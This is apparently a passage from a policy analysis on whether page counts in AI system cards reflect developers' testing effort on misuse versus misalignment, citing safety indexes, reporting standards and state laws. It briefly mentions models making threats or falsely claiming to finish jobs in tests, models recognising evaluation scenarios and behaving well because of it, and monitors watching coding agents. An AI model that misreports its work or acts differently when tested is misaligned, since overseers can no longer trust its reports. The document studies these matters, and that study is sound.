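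These timings do not cover tests of whether a model is aligned, so they cannot show which side costs more overall.

Developers don't run every study for every model, so the effort behind each system card varies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran two controlled trials for Claude Opus 4.6. One tested whether the model could act as a creative expert biologist, and the other had PhD-level experts work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Anthropic ran no such trial for Opus 4.7, relying instead on expert red-teaming, long tasks and automated tests. A similar number of biology pages in the two cards could therefore represent very different amounts of work.

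Automated alignment audits can fill far more pages per hour of staff time. Software can hold and grade thousands of conversations with a model, and the developer can report the results at length, as Anthropic did over 18 pages of Fable 5.1's card. The audits still require computing power, and staff still have to design the scenarios and check the worst cases.

Misuse tests can also use a lot of computing without filling many pages. The description of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 takes up one page, but the search used the equivalent of about 80 years on a single A100 chip. Some published figures for cyber tests are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited software flaws for under $50 in its cheapest runs. UK AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 50 million or 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in simulated network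 attacks. Neither figure gives the total cost, which also depends on the number of runs and the staff time spent preparing them.

The jailbreak search used 700,000 chip-hours, and the laboratory trial used at most 24,000 participant-hours. We can't compare or add these as measures of effort without a price for each kind of hour, and the developers have not published those prices.

Published counts can also miss nearly all of the work on misalignment. OpenAI told the Institute that it uses one of its most capable reasoning models, at the highest reasoning setting, to monitor its internal coding agents for misaligned behaviour. The monitor reads whole conversations across all standard deployments of those agents. This probably uses a lot of computing power every day, including on days when OpenAI releases no model and publishes no system card.

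### What developers leave out

Developers have a reason to publish less about biology, since a realistic test may contain knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The Claude Opus 4 card describes a private set of 33 questions about specific steps in making a biological weapon, but does not make clear whether a model needs to recall facts or plan a project to answer them.

That example comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They examined the spring 2025 model cards for Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no sample question from a chemistry or biology benchmark in any of them. They suggest that developers may fear that published questions would reveal dangerous information or end up in the training data of later models.

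Reed and colleagues think developers could still publish one question from each test with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a pathogen. Developers could also show the full details to an independent organisation, which would then publicly vouch for the test.

Alignment tests are usually less hazardous to describe than misuse tests, since a scenario about an engineer's affair at a fictional company wouldn't help a terrorist. But the worry about training data applies at least as strongly, because a model trained on a description of a scenario might recognise it and behave well for that reason. Companies may also be reluctant to publish embarrassing behaviour by their models. The 90% in the example could therefore be too high.

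Some public work appears outside the main cards. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss by training it specifically to excel at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, a demanding way to find out the worst a model could do. It published the results in a separate paper, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it did not do the same with GPT-5.5. A count of flagship models' cards would therefore miss the whole project.

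American states have begun to require some disclosure. California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Under this law, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, large developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report has to summarise four things:

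- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- any other steps the developer took to follow the framework.

The Institute lists matching duties in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. None of the four items measures hours, money or computing. Because developers only have to publish summaries, they can leave out questions, laboratory protocols and unsuccessful tests without redacting anything.

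The limits on redaction are also uncertain. In a legal commentary on the California law, Martinez (2025) notes that its trade-secret allowance covers the developer's own secrets. A developer might argue that state or federal law also requires it to remove other companies' secrets, but it is unclear which justifications would be enough. This matters for biology because outside organisations write many of the tests. Deloitte, for example, supplied the 33 weapons questions for Opus 4.

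These laws could change page counts even if testing stays the same. The duty follows each company's framework, so it applies most directly to the dangers the framework names. A company whose framework has headings for weapons and hacking but none for misalignment, as was common at the end of 2025, would find it harder to omit its misuse tests than its tests for deception.

### Why some work takes more pages

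Surprising results need more explanation than expected ones. If a model scores about the same as its predecessor on a virology test, one row in a table may be enough. The fall in GPT-5.5's monitoring scores needed a longer explanation. Alignment testing probably produces more surprising results, because its methods are newer and the behaviour is harder to predict.

Published counts also depend on the form of the evidence. A biology benchmark usually produces a score, which readers can compare with the scores of experts or earlier models. An alignment test may produce odd behaviour, such as a threat or a false claim to have finished a job, and readers need an excerpt from the transcript to judge it. Developers can publish such excerpts fairly safely, but they have good reason not to publish a model's best answer about a pathogen. As a result, they disclose a smaller share of their biology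 work and describe it more briefly.

Reusing earlier work can make a card either longer or shorter. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it regards Gemini 3 Pro as its most recent new flagship model under its safety framework, and the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the earlier report. The Institute cites a single page of the newer card for weapons, cyber, AI research, misalignment and manipulation combined. Google had still run new tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking and research skills.

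The Opus 4.7 card covers eight ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm, six of which Anthropic carried forward from its analysis of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Updating an existing argument normally takes less work than writing a new one, but a page count doesn't show the difference.

A card can also include tests that the developer did not use in its decision. The index assigns 19 pages of the Opus 4.7 card to AI research, but Anthropic did not use the research task results to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold. Instead, it relied on trends in the model's capabilities and on a senior employee's judgement of how staff were using the model. The tests still took effort, so they belong in a count of effort, but not in a count of the evidence behind the decision.

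### Longer reports and better reports

Reed and colleagues compared the three cards with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories, covering details such as the number of questions, the scoring method, how human experts performed, and the techniques testers used to get the model's best performance. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so Reed and colleagues used 23.

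Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one card, and the other seven were met by none. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3, but eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was five of 19.

Google's card was 17 pages long and Anthropic's was 124, so length had some connection with detail. But even on its best-reported test, Anthropic's card met fewer than half the criteria.

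A few numbers missing from a report can matter more than several pages of discussion. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test.

A test's format can hide progress between models. OpenAI's o3 card reports that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

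The comparison covers only three cards from a few months of 2025 and leaves out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. Three people scored the cards using their own judgement, although they discussed disagreements and invited the companies to respond. STREAM has no section on alignment tests, so the results can't show whether developers report misuse tests or misalignment tests better. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

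A company can also report its misalignment testing at length without knowing what to do about the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median score for measures to reduce loss-of-control risk was 6%, the lowest of any area within risk treatment, where the overall median was 21%.

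Anthropic promised to develop a positive argument that its models were safe, but gave no plan for doing so. Google said it was researching approaches but did not name them. Anthropic's 2025 system cards therefore had dozens of pages on misalignment tests, while its framework contained little about how it would control a misaligned model.

Those scores measure written commitments rather than practice, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more internally than it promises in public. The 6% median also includes companies such as Cohere and Naver, which are not leading frontier developers. Anthropic replaced its framework while the study was under way.

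### Direct measures

The best way to check page counts would be to compare them with staff numbers or spending. The Future of Life Institute tried to get staff numbers for its July 2026 index by surveying companies. It asked them to list their technical safety research teams and the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers in each, counting each person once.

Five companies answered the survey, but only Z.ai gave a staff count. It reported more than ten technical staff in a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes.

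OpenAI listed eight teams and projects. Going by their names, six concern alignment, oversight or understanding how models reason, and the other two are "Preparedness" and "Dangerous capability evaluations". That is three to one in favour of alignment, whereas the GPT-5.5 card has 0.7 pages on misalignment for every page on misuse.

This contradiction is weak evidence about either measure, because team names are also only a proxy for effort. One team might have five people and another fifty. The survey asked about research, so the list may leave out people who build safeguards against misuse, and much alignment research involves no testing of new models.

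Spending figures are no more specific. OpenAI told the Institute that its foundation would invest at least $1 billion within 12 months, and that a core focus would be "AI resilience", which includes support for independent testing, new industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI did not say how much would go to testing or how it would divide that money between misuse and misalignment.

### The case for using page counts

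Despite these problems, large changes in page counts across one developer's cards can be informative. If the share of work disclosed and the verbosity stay the same, they don't affect the ratio between two cards' page counts. A company that always discloses 30% of its biology work will double its biology pages when it doubles the work, so readers can see the doubling without knowing the 30% figure.

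A company also can't disclose more than 100% of its work, which limits how much of an increase in published pages disclosure can explain. OpenAI's misalignment pages rose from 20 in July 2026 to 51 in September. If greater disclosure were the only cause, OpenAI would have disclosed at most 39% of its misalignment work in July, even if it disclosed all of it in September. Excluding the pages on monitoring, the count rose from about 12 to 23, and the July share would have been at most 52%.

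The same calculation applies to Anthropic's increase from 43 misalignment pages in May 2025 to 69 that September. Fuller disclosure alone could explain the increase only if Anthropic had left at least 38% of its misalignment work out of the Opus 4 card.

A developer could in theory describe the same work at any length, but wordiness is a less convincing explanation for extra pages that describe new tests, as some in OpenAI's September card do. Somebody had to build and run these tests and interpret the results, so the pages are good evidence of some new work, although they don't show how long it took.

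Decreases in published counts are harder to interpret, because a developer can stop disclosing work it still does, or move the material to another document, as Anthropic did with some of its arguments about misalignment. A first appearance, such as the alignment assessment in the Opus 4 card, is also ambiguous, because the developer may have run the tests before it began reporting them.

Comparisons over time are most reliable when the rules for publishing stay the same. A new reporting law, a revised framework or a change in what a developer considers a flagship model could change the share of its testing that the developer discloses. Researchers whose counts span such a change should check whether the number of new tests rose along with the number of pages.

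### What a developer would have to report

A developer could make most of this guesswork unnecessary with a short table, giving the following figures for each danger:

- **Staff time:** hours worked by employees and contractors, with the hours of study participants listed separately.
- **Computing:** chip-hours used for testing, or the percentage of all testing computation if the total is commercially sensitive.
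- **Outside spending:** payments to evaluators, experts and laboratories, plus the value of free access to models.
- **Tests run and tests described:** both numbers, so that readers can estimate how much the developer left out.
- **New and reused work:** which tests the developer built or ran for this model, and which results it carried over.

Publishing test counts would not help anyone make a weapon. A developer could report that it ran 20 biology tests and described six without revealing any of the questions. Developers should report counts for a fixed period, such as a year, as well as for individual models, because a large laboratory trial may inform decisions about several releases.

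STREAM already asks how many times testers ran each evaluation and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Extending it to alignment tests would make them easier to compare with misuse tests.

Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to confidential records, including how a company allocates its computing, and letting them interview staff. Auditors could then confirm the totals without publishing the records. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and give the auditor unredacted copies of what they publish. But the audit covers whether a company followed its framework, so it might not examine how the company divided its effort.

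Developers would still have to decide where to record work relevant to both misuse and misalignment, such as tests of a model's ability to hack or do AI research. If they reported this work in a separate column, readers could decide for themselves how to count it.
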